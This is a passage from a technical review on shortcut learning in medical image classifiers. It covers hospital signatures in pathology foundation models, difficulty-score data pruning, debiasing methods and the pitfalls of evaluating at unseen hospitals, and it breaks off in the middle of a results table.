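In medicine, pretraining on different datasets can produce equally accurate models that differ in their use of shortcuts. In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks pretrained on RadImageNet, the radiology collection. They fine-tuned both to find masses in 248 chest X-rays and 500 CT slices. In some of the training images with a mass, they added a small tag, smoothed the image slightly or added faint noise. At test time, they applied the same change to every image without a mass instead.

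On ordinary test images, the two kinds of network performed about equally well. On the reversed CT images, the ImageNet network's AUROC fell as the cue was added to more of the training images with a mass. Going from none of those images to all of them lowered it from 0.84 to 0.02 for the tag and from 0.70 to 0.01 for smoothing. An AUROC near zero means that the network rated almost every healthy image as more likely to show a mass than almost every image that had one. The RadImageNet network's AUROC fell to 0.22 for the tag, but only from 0.83 to 0.60 for smoothing.

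A third task used a natural cue, the patient's sex. The networks were trained to detect a partly collapsed lung in X-rays, and the researchers chose the training images so that being female predicted the disease. RadImageNet again did better on the reversed test, by 0.12 on average. The gap was smaller than for the tag or smoothing but still statistically significant.

RadImageNet pretraining was not always better than ImageNet pretraining. When noise was added to X-rays, both networks relied on it to a similar extent, possibly because RadImageNet contains no X-rays. Networks with random starting weights seemed to rely less on the shortcuts on X-rays, but mainly because they tended to predict the more common class, "no mass". On the CT data, where the classes were balanced, their performance fell about as much as the ImageNet networks' did.

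These results do not contradict the rule that pretraining does not help with misleading patterns in the fine-tuning data. For the three planted cues, no healthy training image had the cue, so the test images were a new combination and the shift was out-of-support. When every image with a mass had the tag, the tag also separated the classes perfectly, so the theorem's second assumption failed. The experiments show that pretraining can matter a great deal when there are no counterexamples, but not that it makes counterexamples unnecessary, since a tag still ruined the RadImageNet network's performance.

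### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathology is a stronger test because its foundation models were pretrained on far more medical images. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, examined nine of them, pretrained on up to 1.5 million slides. They froze each model and trained a linear classifier on its features to identify the hospital. The classifiers distinguished two Dutch hospitals almost perfectly and, for most of the models, distinguished five sources of lung-cancer slides with more than 90% accuracy.

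The researchers then trained linear classifiers to detect tumours in patches from the two Dutch hospitals. They changed the link between hospital and tumour but kept the dataset at 30,000 patches, half with tumour and half without.

| Tumour share, first hospital | Tumour share, second hospital | Counterexamples in training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 15,000 |
| 67% | 33% | 10,000 |
| 83% | 17% | 5,000 |
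| 100% | 0% | 0 |

In the test data, all the healthy patches came from the first hospital and all the tumour patches from the second. Accuracy was generally above 90% after training on the balanced data. It dropped significantly with the 83% and 17% mixture, and was worse than guessing with no counterexamples. The pretrained models and the number of patches stayed the same, so the drop came from changing the composition of the labelled data.

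Standardising the stain colours helped with the more unbalanced mixtures, but accuracy without counterexamples was still below 50%. For most models, a linear classifier could still identify the Dutch hospitals with more than 97% accuracy after standardisation, so much of the hospital's signature comes from something other than the overall colour.

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, found the same problem in whole-slide diagnosis, which combines the features of many patches. They tested six newer models on skin, breast and lung datasets, each with slides from two centres. They measured the link between centre and diagnosis with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no link to 1 for a perfect one. When slides are split equally between the two centres and between the two diagnoses, V is the difference between the centres' disease rates, so rates of 83% and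 17% give a V of about 0.67.

Accuracy on unlinked test slides consistently fell as V rose in the training data, but it also depended on the pretrained model. With one common way of combining patches, accuracy averaged over the datasets and the whole range of V was 85.0% for CONCH and 67.3% for Kaiko. This average reflects general accuracy as well as resistance to the shortcut, so the 18-point gap does not measure robustness alone. CONCH and KEEP, the two models whose features were least organised by centre, both learned from images and text together.

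Larger and more varied pretraining collections have not solved the problem either. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the comparison of 20 pathology models mentioned earlier, reports that the source hospital could be identified from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it associated the patch's hospital with healthy tissue. Models also trained on text were among the most robust, but all 20 had robustness problems.

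### Learning from a few counterexamples

A good argument for relying on pretraining is that a pretrained network may learn more from each counterexample, so it might resist a shortcut without any balancing. Tu and colleagues found this effect in language models in a 2020 study that Cohen-Wang and colleagues discuss. Cohen-Wang's group may have seen it too in their tint experiment, where pretrained models had more effective robustness when 90% of the training images had their class's tint than when half did. At 90%, images with random tints were so rare that the shift was close to out-of-support, where pretraining helps.

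The Dutch tumour experiment fits this explanation. The newer foundation models encoded the hospital more strongly than the older ones did, yet they were somewhat more accurate on the two intermediate mixtures. Without the counterexamples, the newer models failed too. Kömen and colleagues did not establish why the newer models did better, and their models differed in size and design as well as pretraining.

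If the reply is right, some filters become more dangerous. At 2,500 patches per slide, the 5,000 counterexamples in the third mixture would fill only two slides. A filter that removed those two slides as unusual would leave the model with no evidence against the shortcut. Filters based on difficulty scores carry this risk, because a model that relies on a shortcut gives counterexamples high difficulty scores.

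A developer with a strong pretrained model might therefore do better to remove images that fit the shortcut and keep the counterexamples. One way to do this is to undersample hospital B's healthy patients, as in the earlier two-hospital example.

### Removing the hospital from the features

Developers can try to remove the hospital's signature from the pretrained features instead of filtering the labelled data. If they succeed, a classifier trained on those features can't learn to link the signature to the disease.

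ComBat, a method from genetics, shifts and rescales the features from each hospital so that their averages and spreads match across hospitals. Carretero and colleagues applied it in 48 combinations of model, dataset and way of combining patches. It lowered their combined measure of accuracy and robustness in 34 combinations and raised it in 14, and the average change was −0.63 points. It often helped on the Dutch lymph-node slides, where one of CONCH's scores rose from 66.2 to 74.0, but it nearly always hurt on breast-cancer slides from TCGA.

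A likely reason is that hospital and disease are hard to separate when they are strongly linked. If most of one hospital's patients are sick, part of the difference between the hospitals' average features comes from the disease, so removing the whole difference would also remove signs of disease. Balanced labelled data would make the correction easier, so this alternative to filtering may depend on having such data.

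An adversarial method trains a small additional network on top of the frozen model. One classifier uses the network's output to predict the disease, and another uses it to predict the hospital. The network learns to make the first classifier more accurate and the second less accurate. In *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, Zhang (2025) tested this method on breast-cancer slides from four hospitals.

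| Model | Hospital AUROC before | Hospital AUROC after | Disease accuracy before | Disease accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 0.96 | 0.51 | 92% | 92% |
| Virchow | 0.91 | 0.49 | 91% | 91% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 87% | 86% |

For UNI2-h and Virchow, the hospital classifier ended up no better than guessing, and disease accuracy did not change. But the test was easy. Zhang kept only the patches that another model classified correctly with high confidence, about a tenth of those sampled. The same four hospitals supplied the training and test slides, and their disease classes were balanced. The results show that the method can hide the source hospital without much harm to disease accuracy, but not that it improves diagnoses at a new hospital.

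Zhang's later paper, *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), reports that the approach maintained or improved disease classification, particularly on data from outside the training domain. In *fmMAP*, Nguyen and Ho also transformed the features of eight foundation models, which made the source hospital harder to predict and raised the accuracy of tissue classification to more than 96%.

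### Retraining the model on matched slides

Developers can also change the foundation model itself. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes SPECTRA, which uses images of the same tissue prepared with 13 staining protocols and scanned on seven machines. The network receives a patch with one combination of stain and scanner and must find the matching location among 900 patches with another combination. Because all 900 candidates share the same stain and scanner, the network has to use the tissue to find the match.

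The researchers measured the result with the robustness index, which looks at the patches whose features are closest to those of a given patch:

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same class from other hospitals, and OS is the number with a different class from the same hospital. If SO is 60 and OS is 40, the index is 0.6. SPECTRA raised the index for all seven models it was applied to. Phikon-v2 improved most, from 0.470 to 0.836, and Virchow2 least, from 0.861 to 0.909. The researchers used this index to decide when to stop training, so these figures probably overstate the improvement.

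Average AUROC also rose on 38 classification tasks from an independent cancer collection, by between 0.009 and 0.038 depending on the model. But calibration worsened for four of the seven models, and scores on one set of TCGA images fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by five points on average.

That decline could be desirable, because SPECTRA may have removed a shortcut. In TCGA, each source code stands for one institution and one cancer type, so a model that recognises the source can guess the cancer. But SPECTRA may instead have removed useful biological detail, and the experiments cannot distinguish these explanations. Testing on data where the link between source and cancer is reversed would help, because accuracy there should rise if the model lost a shortcut and fall if it lost biological detail.

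SPECTRA also addresses only one source of hospital shortcuts. It trains a network to ignore differences in stains and scanners, but a hospital's patients may also differ from those elsewhere in age or in how advanced their disease is. A classifier could still learn to rely on those differences if they were correlated with the diagnosis in the labelled data.

### Varying the filter and the starting point together

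None of these medical studies varied both the filter and the pretraining. Kömen and colleagues came closest, with nine pretrained models and four training mixtures of equal size, but they built each mixture to a chosen specification instead of filtering an existing dataset. They also kept the models frozen, so their results may not apply to full fine-tuning.

A direct test would start with a labelled dataset in which the hospital predicts the disease. Researchers would make a filtered version and a random-removal control, then fine-tune networks on each from random weights, ImageNet weights and a medical foundation model. If pretraining makes filtering unnecessary, filtering should have almost no advantage over random removal for the foundation model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule predicts that the advantage will remain large when the test data reverse the link between hospital and disease.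 To test the effect of a poor starting point, the researchers could add a second filter that removes one hospital entirely, and a network pretrained on data with the same misleading link. The theorem suggests that this network would benefit from balancing the data but much less from removing the hospital.

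## Can harmful images be found without knowing the shortcut?

Balancing requires knowing which hospital each image came from, and the standard version of D3M requires group labels for its validation images. A developer who does not know the shortcut has only the images, their disease labels and the behaviour of a network trained on them. Many researchers therefore rank images by how hard they are for a network to learn, but they disagree about whether to delete the hardest or the easiest. Some delete hard images because a few of them may teach the network the shortcut, while others keep them because they are often counterexamples to it. Both groups' experiments used everyday photographs, handwritten digits and text, not medical images.

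### Difficulty scores

The EL2N score measures how far a network's prediction is from the label:

EL2N = √ Σ (pₖ − yₖ)²

The sum runs over the classes, where pₖ is the probability the network gives class k, and yₖ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. With two classes, an image scores 0.14 if the network gives the labelled class a probability of 90%, and 1.13 if that probability is 20%. Researchers often calculate the score early in training, before the network has memorised individual images.

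The forgetting score counts how many times the network switches from classifying an image correctly to misclassifying it. If its answers over five passes are right, wrong, right, right and wrong, the score is 2. An uncertainty score uses the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when the network assigns every class the same probability.

Embedding-distance scores use a pretrained network's features. One version measures how far an image is from the nearest cluster centre, and another measures how far it is from the centre of its own class. The first ignores labels, so it can detect an unusual image but not a wrong label.

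### How a few hard images teach a shortcut

*Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) makes the case for removing hard images. Mulchandani and Kim studied shortcuts too weak for existing methods to detect. In one experiment, they trained a network to tell men from women in CelebA photographs. Some of the men in the training set wore glasses but none of the women did, and the network came to mistake women with glasses for men. The share of men with glasses is 10% in the paper's main text but half in a set described in its appendix, so it is unclear how weak this shortcut was.

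To find out which images cause a network to learn a shortcut, Mulchandani and Kim used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They scored the difficulty of each image, then drew a line through 100 images of one class, or 0.2% of the training set. At test time they drew the same line through every image of another class. The network misclassified almost all of these test images as the first class when the 100 training images were the hardest of their class, and almost none when they were the easiest. With the easiest images, the network began to use the line in the first few passes through the training data but later stopped relying on it.

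Logistic regression suggests why. During training, each image changes a cue's weight in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the correct label. If a clear sign of the class has raised p to 0.99, the image adds almost nothing to the shortcut's weight. If the sign is faint and p is 0.3, the image adds 70 times as much. By the same reasoning, a network would learn to rely on chest tubes much more from an X-ray with a tube and a barely visible collapsed lung than from one with a tube and an obvious collapse.

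Easy examples can still do some harm, though. Mulchandani and Kim repeated the experiment with MultiNLI's sentence pairs, adding the word "never" to 100 of the 57,498 contradictions. Worst-group accuracy fell from 67.4% without the added word to 55.2% when it was in the easiest contradictions and 1.0% when it was in the hardest.

In the CelebA experiment, removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. Removing as many as 97% of the men with glasses, starting with the easiest, did not help. Both tests required knowing who wore glasses. Because the shortcut was weak, however, photographs with glasses were about as common among hard images as among easy ones. Mulchandani and Kim therefore removed the same small share of the hardest images from each class, without using the glasses labels. This also removed the hardest photographs with glasses,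 and accuracy on women with glasses rose again. In another test, the same method led a network to mistake fewer dog sleds for skis, an error it made because both appear in snowy scenes.

### When hard images are counterexamples

The rule changes when the shortcut is strong. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, the line caused the network to misclassify 58% of the test images, and almost all the training images with the line were in the easier half of the ranking. When a weaker line caused the network to misclassify only 14% of the test images, the training images with the line were spread evenly across the ranking. A strong shortcut makes an image look easy even when it shows only a faint sign of its class, so the hardest images are mostly ones without the shortcut.

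For strong shortcuts, Mulchandani and Kim recommend removing only the hardest training examples that contain the shortcut. Doing this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 65.9% to 75.9% on MultiNLI. However, the method required group labels for the training examples, so these results do not show that a developer can filter without knowing the shortcut. On Waterbirds, they also made the two classes equal in size, which may account for part of the gain.

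Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition under which counterexamples look hard. In a simplified model of a neural network, the shortcut dominates early training if

βₛ (2α − 1) > β_c

where α is the share of images that fit the shortcut, and βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and of the real sign. Early in training, images that fit the shortcut then have an expected loss below log 2, the loss from guessing between two classes. Counterexamples have a loss above log 2, however clear the real sign is. If 95% of images fit the shortcut, it only has to be 1.11 times as strong as the real sign. At 82.5%, the figure for the two pooled hospitals in the earlier example, it has to be 1.54 times as strong, and at 60%, five times. The model assumes that every image either fits or contradicts the shortcut,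 so it does not cover a cue that is absent from most images, such as glasses.

### Ten datasets compared

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested difficulty scores much more broadly, using ten datasets with known shortcuts and five scores: EL2N, forgetting, uncertainty and the two embedding distances. They compared five ways of selecting images: the hardest, the easiest, those nearest the median, a sample from every level of difficulty, and a random sample. As a reference, they also drew a random sample with equal numbers from each group, as far as the data allowed. Drawing this balanced sample requires knowing the shortcut.

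The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent after training on 40% of each dataset, with difficulty measured by EL2N. The random subset is the random-removal control, so the last column shows the effect of choosing hard images rather than random ones.

| Dataset | Random | Group-balanced | Hardest | Easiest | Hardest − random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cMNIST (coloured digits) | 62.0 | 84.4 | 87.2 | 0.0 | +25.2 |
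| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 83.3 | 74.6 | 30.2 | +16.4 |
| UrbanCars-B | 44.8 | 64.0 | 52.0 | 15.6 | +7.2 |
| UrbanCars-A (several shortcuts) | 16.8 | 50.4 | 23.2 | 7.2 | +6.4 |
| MetaShift (photographs) | 73.8 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 58.6 | +4.7 |
| UrbanCars-C (nearby-object shortcut) | 52.0 | 61.6 | 54.0 | 49.6 | +2.0 |
| NICO-spurious (photographs) | 44.0 | 40.0 | 44.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 77.4 | 72.0 | 63.0 | 43.2 | −14.4 |
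| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 60.5 | 57.6 | 46.0 | 46.0 | −14.5 |
| CelebA hair (faces) | 58.9 | 71.1 | 38.3 | 79.0 | −20.6 |

Of the ten datasets, hard images did better than random ones on six and worse on three, though differences of a few points may be noise. Hard images did better than easy ones on eight. On CelebA hair the order reversed, and easy images did better than even the group-balanced sample.

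To see whether selection weakened the shortcut, Dharmasiri and colleagues calculated a bias level for each subset:

bias level = largest value of P(attribute | label) / P(attribute)

In the two-hospital example, hospital A supplies 93% of the diseased images and 50% of all images, for a bias level of 1.87. Exact balancing would lower it to 1. On UrbanCars-C, the hardest tenth of the images had a bias level of 1.54, compared with 1.92 for a random tenth and 2.0 for the easiest tenth. Selecting hard images by EL2N therefore tends to keep counterexamples.

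On the more realistic datasets, embedding distances did little to identify counterexamples. On UrbanCars-C, ranking images by distance from their class centre identified counterexamples with an average precision of 5.2%, against 5.0% for a random ranking. A filter based on these distances is therefore less useful for protecting counterexamples, though it is also less likely to delete them by accident.

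A lower bias level did not guarantee a more robust model. When subsets were very small, the hardest examples often gave the worst results despite having the lowest bias level. On Waterbirds, hard examples became useful once the subset exceeded roughly 10% of the data, but on CivilComments they were still worse than random examples at 40%.

Dharmasiri and colleagues then chose the hardest, easiest or random images within each group, taking the same number from each group. Training on the hardest images still gave worse results than training on random ones, so group balance could not explain the failure. Difficulty scores are also high for mislabeled images and for images too unusual for the network to learn much from. Discarding the hardest 3% before selecting hard images improved results for several of the small subsets that had failed, even though it raised their bias level.

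### Reconciling the two approaches

The two approaches are partly compatible, because Mulchandani and Kim remove a small share of the hardest images, while Dharmasiri and colleagues keep the hardest 40% in their main comparison. A developer could discard the hardest 3% and keep the next 37%. Three properties of the data probably explain most of the remaining conflict.

| Property of the data | Effect of removing the hardest images | Evidence |
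|---|---|---|
| The shortcut is weak | Removes the images that teach it most | Shown for glasses in CelebA and snowy scenes |
| The shortcut is strong and counterexamples are scarce | Removes the images that contradict it | Experiments show that counterexamples score as hard; the harm from deleting them is inferred |
| Many labels are wrong | Removes errors along with useful images | Shown in part by the 3% test; inferred for CelebA hair |

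The risk of removing hard images depends on how many counterexamples to the shortcut the training set contains. Mulchandani and Kim's CelebA training set had no women with glasses, so there were no counterexamples to delete. In Waterbirds, only about 5% of the training images are counterexamples, and a filter that removed the hardest 5% could delete most of them.

Wrong labels plausibly contributed to the reversal on CelebA hair, since Jain and colleagues found many wrong age labels in the same collection. But wrong labels cannot fully explain it, because Dharmasiri and colleagues found almost the same reversal (41.7% for hard images and 78.9% for easy ones) with the cluster-distance score, which ignores labels. Unusual or poor photographs may also have contributed.

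This explanation is hard to apply in practice, because a developer who does not know the shortcut usually does not know how strong it is or how many counterexamples there are. Dharmasiri and colleagues suggest favouring hard images only if the subset is large enough that a model trained on it performs at least as well as one trained on a random subset of the same size. Average accuracy can show that a subset is too small or too noisy, but not that the model still relies on a shortcut.

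### Scoring the shortcut and the real sign separately

Fazla and Hashemi try to avoid the choice between hard and easy images by giving each image two scores. One measures how hard the shortcut is to learn from the image, and the other measures how hard the real sign is to learn. Their method has three steps and does not use group labels.

1. Train a network to rely on the shortcut. After each pass through the data, the method gives more weight to the images with the lowest loss. Because networks tend to learn a strong shortcut first, these are mostly images that fit it.
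2. Freeze that network and train another to learn what it missed. The second network's loss is ℓ(y, f_c(x) + log fₛ(x)), where f_c(x) is its own output and fₛ(x) contains the first network's probabilities. Suppose f_c(x) is still zero for every class. If the first network gives the correct label 95%, the loss is only 0.05, so there is little left to learn from the image. If it gives a counterexample's correct label 5%, the loss is 3.0. The second network therefore learns mostly from counterexamples, where the shortcut does not help.
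3. Average each network's own loss on every image over training, and use the two averages to select images. The method first keeps images that the first network found hard, up to the planned size of the subset. It fills the remaining places with images that fit the shortcut but have an easy real sign. If the subset is very small, it instead samples these images from every level of difficulty to preserve variety.

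The third step combines the two approaches. It keeps likely counterexamples and tends to drop the images Mulchandani and Kim consider most harmful, those with an easy shortcut and a hard real sign.

Fazla and Hashemi compared the method with other ways of selecting 10% of the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | All data | Random 10% | Hardest 10% by EL2N | Group-balanced 10% | Two-score 10% |
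|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2 | 62.2 | 88.1 | 92.7 | 91.9 |
| cMNIST | 56.6 | 1.8 | 52.7 | 71.7 | 83.4 |
| MetaShift | 73.2 | 66.0 | 35.2 | 70.1 | 79.4 |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0 | 51.1 | 28.5 | 84.0 | 84.3 |

The two-score method did much better than random selection on every dataset, and better than training on all the data. It roughly matched or exceeded group-balanced selection, which needs group labels. EL2N alone was far less dependable. Training on the images it ranked hardest helped on Waterbirds but did worse than training on random images on MetaShift and UrbanCars-B. The gain on Waterbirds came with a drop in average accuracy, from 98.0% with all the data to 92.8%.

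Researchers can also check the scores directly on Waterbirds, because each bird can be separated from its background. For the 100 images in which the method rated the real sign (the bird) hardest, the scores closely matched those from a network trained on the birds alone, with a cosine similarity of 0.918 (1 is the maximum).

The method would be riskier with medical images. Mislabeled images are also hard for the first network, so the third step would tend to keep them. The method also relies on the shortcut being the feature a network learns first. On chest X-rays, the first feature learned might instead be an obvious sign of disease, such as a large area of white lung, and the first score would then separate severe cases from mild ones.

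### Filters that delete whole classes

Filtering by difficulty score can also change the mix of diagnoses. In *DROP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found that popular scores can widen accuracy gaps between classes. One score, based on how much a network's predictions fluctuate during training, removed entire classes from CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, when only 10% of the images were kept. Average accuracy was still high compared with other methods, which hid the loss.

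Their alternative, DRoP, uses difficulty to decide how many images to keep from each class but selects the images at random. The share it keeps from class k is

dₖ = d (1 − rₖ) / Z

where d is the share of the whole dataset to keep, rₖ is the accuracy on that class's validation images, and Z scales the shares so that they produce the right total. Suppose two classes are equally large, with accuracies of 90% and 70%, and the developer wants to keep half the data. DRoP keeps 25% of the first class and 75% of the second. If the formula gives a share above 100%, DRoP keeps the whole class and distributes the excess among the others.

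When DRoP removed half of CIFAR-100, accuracy on the worst class rose from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by less than six points. Within classes, choosing images at random generally worked better than choosing hard ones, which fits Dharmasiri and colleagues' result for groups.

DRoP requires only disease labels and could protect a rare diagnosis from a filter that treats its images as errors. However, it would not remove a link between hospital and disease, because it selects images at random within each class, which keeps roughly the same mix of hospitals. Vysogorets and colleagues also report better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but most of their experiments concern differences between classes rather than shortcuts.

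### Removing an image from a trained model

Even a filter that finds every harmful image will fail if the developer does not remove the images' influence from the model. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a visual pattern to a few training images of one class in datasets of digits, clothing and everyday objects. For some patterns, one to three such images among at least 50,000 were enough to noticeably raise the predicted probability of that class on many test images. With 10 to 100 such training images, accuracy on test images with the pattern generally fell further.

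Yang and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcut with two common deletion methods, giving each method the exact list of images that contained the pattern. Incremental retraining continues to train the existing network on the remaining data, in this case for 70 more passes. The group influence method estimates how the weights would have differed without the deleted images:

new weights ≈ old weights + (1/n) H⁻¹ Σ ∇L(zᵢ)

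n is the number of training images, the sum is over the deleted images zᵢ, and H and ∇L are the Hessian and gradient of the loss, as in other influence functions. After either method, the networks responded to the pattern about as strongly as before.

Neither method retrains the model from scratch. A new network trained from random weights on only the remaining images cannot learn the link, because those images don't contain the pattern. Incremental retraining starts from weights that already contain the link, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theorem suggests that training on the remaining images would change those weights little.

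Fine-tuning a hospital's old model on a filtered dataset is therefore close to incremental retraining, and the shortcut may remain. D3M avoids this by training a new model after filtering. If the developer has to start from the old model, adding counterexamples may work better than only deleting images, because they train the network to give the shortcut less weight, though Yang and colleagues did not test this.

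### Hard images in medicine

Medical images can be hard to classify for several reasons that need different responses. If a two-class network gives the labelled class a probability of 10% for each of four X-rays, all four have an EL2N score of 1.27.

| X-ray | Why the network finds it hard | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia labelled "no pneumonia" | The label is wrong | Correct the label |
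| Healthy patient at a hospital where most patients are sick | The image contradicts the hospital shortcut | Keep it |
| Patient with a rare form of pneumonia | The training data has few similar images | Keep it and look for more |
| Patient scanned on an unusual machine | The image looks unfamiliar | Keep it if other patients will be scanned that way, and check whether the machine predicts the label |

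A filter that removes hard images would treat all four alike. The earlier medical experiments that removed low-value or badly outlined images mainly targeted errors in labels and outlines, so their success does not show that hard images are safe to delete when a shortcut is present. When the hospital is a strong shortcut, as in the pneumonia study, many hard images could be the counterexamples most useful for training.

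Developers can look for common features among the images that a model gets wrong. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested this approach on 223,228 chest X-rays from CheXpert Plus, a version of CheXpert with more information about each patient and image. They trained a network to detect an enlarged heart, then used its predictions and features from CLIP to cluster the images into 15 subgroups without group labels. They fitted the clusters on validation images and measured accuracy on separate test images.

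Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the discovered subgroups, compared with 0.80 to 0.95 across groups based on recorded information such as age, sex, X-ray angle and other diseases. The range is wider partly because the clustering used the network's predictions. The subgroup with an accuracy of 0.61 consists almost entirely of images that the network classified as positive, so nearly all its errors are false positives. Without this subgroup, the lowest accuracy is 0.76, and the range is about as wide as for the recorded groups.

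The differences in sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts that the network detects, are more useful. Sensitivity was only 0.10 in a subgroup with many heavy men, but at least 0.39 in every recorded group. A hospital could send X-rays from this subgroup to a radiologist even without knowing why the network fails on them.

Bissoto and colleagues tested the method by planting two shortcuts in the X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, both linked to the disease. Without information about either shortcut, the clustering separated the images into groups with neither, one or both. This is good evidence that the method can find obvious shortcuts, but the researchers deliberately made these two very influential, and a subtler one, such as a faint scanner texture, could be harder to isolate.

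The researchers compared each subgroup of the original X-rays with the recorded information and looked at sample images. One low-accuracy subgroup contained many patients with pacemakers. They used membership in this subgroup as the group label and retrained the network to do better on its worst-performing group. Balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, but only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so the gain could be due to chance. The method reweighted the training images and did not delete any.

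Several subgroups had no clear explanation. Sensitivity differed by 24 percentage points between two subgroups that both contained many patients with tubes and other support devices, and nothing in the recorded information explained the gap. Replacing CLIP with a model trained on biomedical images produced different subgroups, some more closely associated with lung disease. A subgroup therefore gives a doctor reason to inspect the images but doesn't prove that the network is using a particular shortcut.

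If the doctor recognises a shared cue, the developer can label it in the validation images and use D3M, or balance the training data. If the images share a rare disease or a labelling error, the developer can collect more cases of the disease or correct the labels. Bissoto and colleagues did not test filtering based on their subgroups, so it is unknown whether such filtering would work better than removing the same number of X-rays at random.

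## Does filtering help at an unseen hospital?

Filtering would be most useful if it helped at hospitals that supplied no data, but many studies that report better generalisation use an easier test. The test images in these studies can come from three kinds of hospital.

| Source of the test images | What developers have already used from that hospital | What a gain means |
|---|---|---|
| New patients at a training hospital | Images and labels, to train the model | The model is better on familiar kinds of images |
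| A hospital that guided the filter | Images, labels or test results, to choose training images or settings | The filter can tailor the training data to a known hospital |
| An unseen hospital | Nothing | The gain may carry over to other new hospitals |

*Pyramid-level training with stain normalization for breast cancer lymph-node metastasis segmentation* (2026) trained a network on patches selected partly by clustering and tested it on different slides from the same hospitals. The average Dice score was between 0.904 and 0.921 at each of the five Camelyon17 centres. These steady scores don't show how the network would perform at an unseen hospital, and the researchers acknowledge that they are not independent external validation.

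Strijbis and colleagues' outside dataset helped guide their filter, and Guo and colleagues' MedShift experiment filtered only test images.

### Choosing how much to remove

If a developer tries several cut-offs at the test hospital and reports the best one, the result will usually look like a gain even if the filter does nothing. The expected size of this false gain is

false gain = c × σ / √r

where σ is the standard deviation between training runs, r is the number of runs averaged for each cut-off, and c is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are cut-offs. In Camelyon17-WILDS, σ was 6.4 percentage points at the test hospital. Assuming the runs vary independently and follow a normal distribution, a useless filter would produce these gains:

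| Cut-offs tried | c | False gain, one run each | False gain, ten runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 points | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 7.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.8 points | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 12.0 points | 3.8 points |

A random-removal control corrects for this only if the developer tries as many cut-offs for random removal as for the filter and keeps the best. Trying only one for random removal gives the filter an unfair advantage.

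More runs reduce the noise, but even if removing 30% of the images is best for the test hospital, it might be wrong for the next one. Camelyon17-WILDS allows a fairer procedure because a developer can choose the cut-off at the fourth hospital and then test once at the fifth.

### Selecting sources for a Camelyon17 hospital

Miao and Sankaran (2022) studied which training images to use for a particular Camelyon17 hospital. They treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to work out which slot machine pays best while playing. Their method divides the available images into subsets, for instance by hospital, and repeats four steps:

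1. For each subset k, draw a random number from a Beta(αₖ, βₖ) distribution, which represents the current estimate of how often images from k help.
2. Take the subset with the highest number and add 30 random patches from it to the training data.
3. Train the network further and measure its accuracy at the target hospital.
4. If accuracy rose, add 1 to αₖ. Otherwise, add 1 to βₖ.

If α and β both start at 1, a subset that has helped eight times out of ten has an estimated success rate of 9/12, or 75%. Because the draw is random, less successful subsets are still tried occasionally and may turn out to be useful.

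Step 3 requires labelled images from the target hospital, and Miao and Sankaran report the same accuracy that they use to guide the selection. The experiment therefore shows how well the method works at a known hospital, not at an unseen one.

With hospital 5 as the target, accuracy settled between 0.8 and 0.9 when the pool included other patches from hospital 5, and between 0.6 and 0.75 when it didn't. When those patches were available and the method could select by hospital, it drew mostly on hospital 5. As a control, the researchers divided the pool into random subsets, which did not differ in any meaningful way. The control did about as well as the method in both cases, so the benefit came from having hospital 5's images in the pool, not from selecting them.

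A follow-up experiment varied the number of patches from hospital 5 in a pool that also held 1,500 patches from each of the other four hospitals. When hospital 5's patches were scarce, choosing by hospital clearly outperformed the random subsets, because the method could select those patches repeatedly. The advantage shrank once hospital 5 supplied as many patches as the others. With hospital 1 as the target, selection made no noticeable difference.

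### Selecting varied patches

Varnava, Jakate and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalization for segmentation of lymph node metastasis in breast cancer*, selected training patches without using data from the target hospitals. They started with about 230,000 patches from 270 slides at two Dutch centres. They used a pretrained network to extract features from each patch, clustered the patches by those features, and sampled evenly from the clusters to get a training set of about 35,000. They tried one network pretrained on ImageNet and another pretrained on tissue images. As a control, they also sampled patches at random.

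For each of the three methods, they built seven training sets, each with a different share of patches that were only partly tumour. They trained five networks on each set and tested them on 237 slides, including 68 from two centres whose scanners had supplied no training images. The table gives the average F1 score for deciding whether a slide contains a metastasis larger than 0.2 mm.

| Share of partly tumorous patches | Random sampling | Tissue-feature clusters | ImageNet-feature clusters |
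|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.648 | 0.639 | 0.603 |
| 10% | 0.626 | 0.570 | 0.551 |
| 20% | 0.565 | 0.546 | 0.570 |
| 30% | 0.562 | 0.515 | 0.504 |
| 40% | 0.518 | 0.471 | 0.462 |
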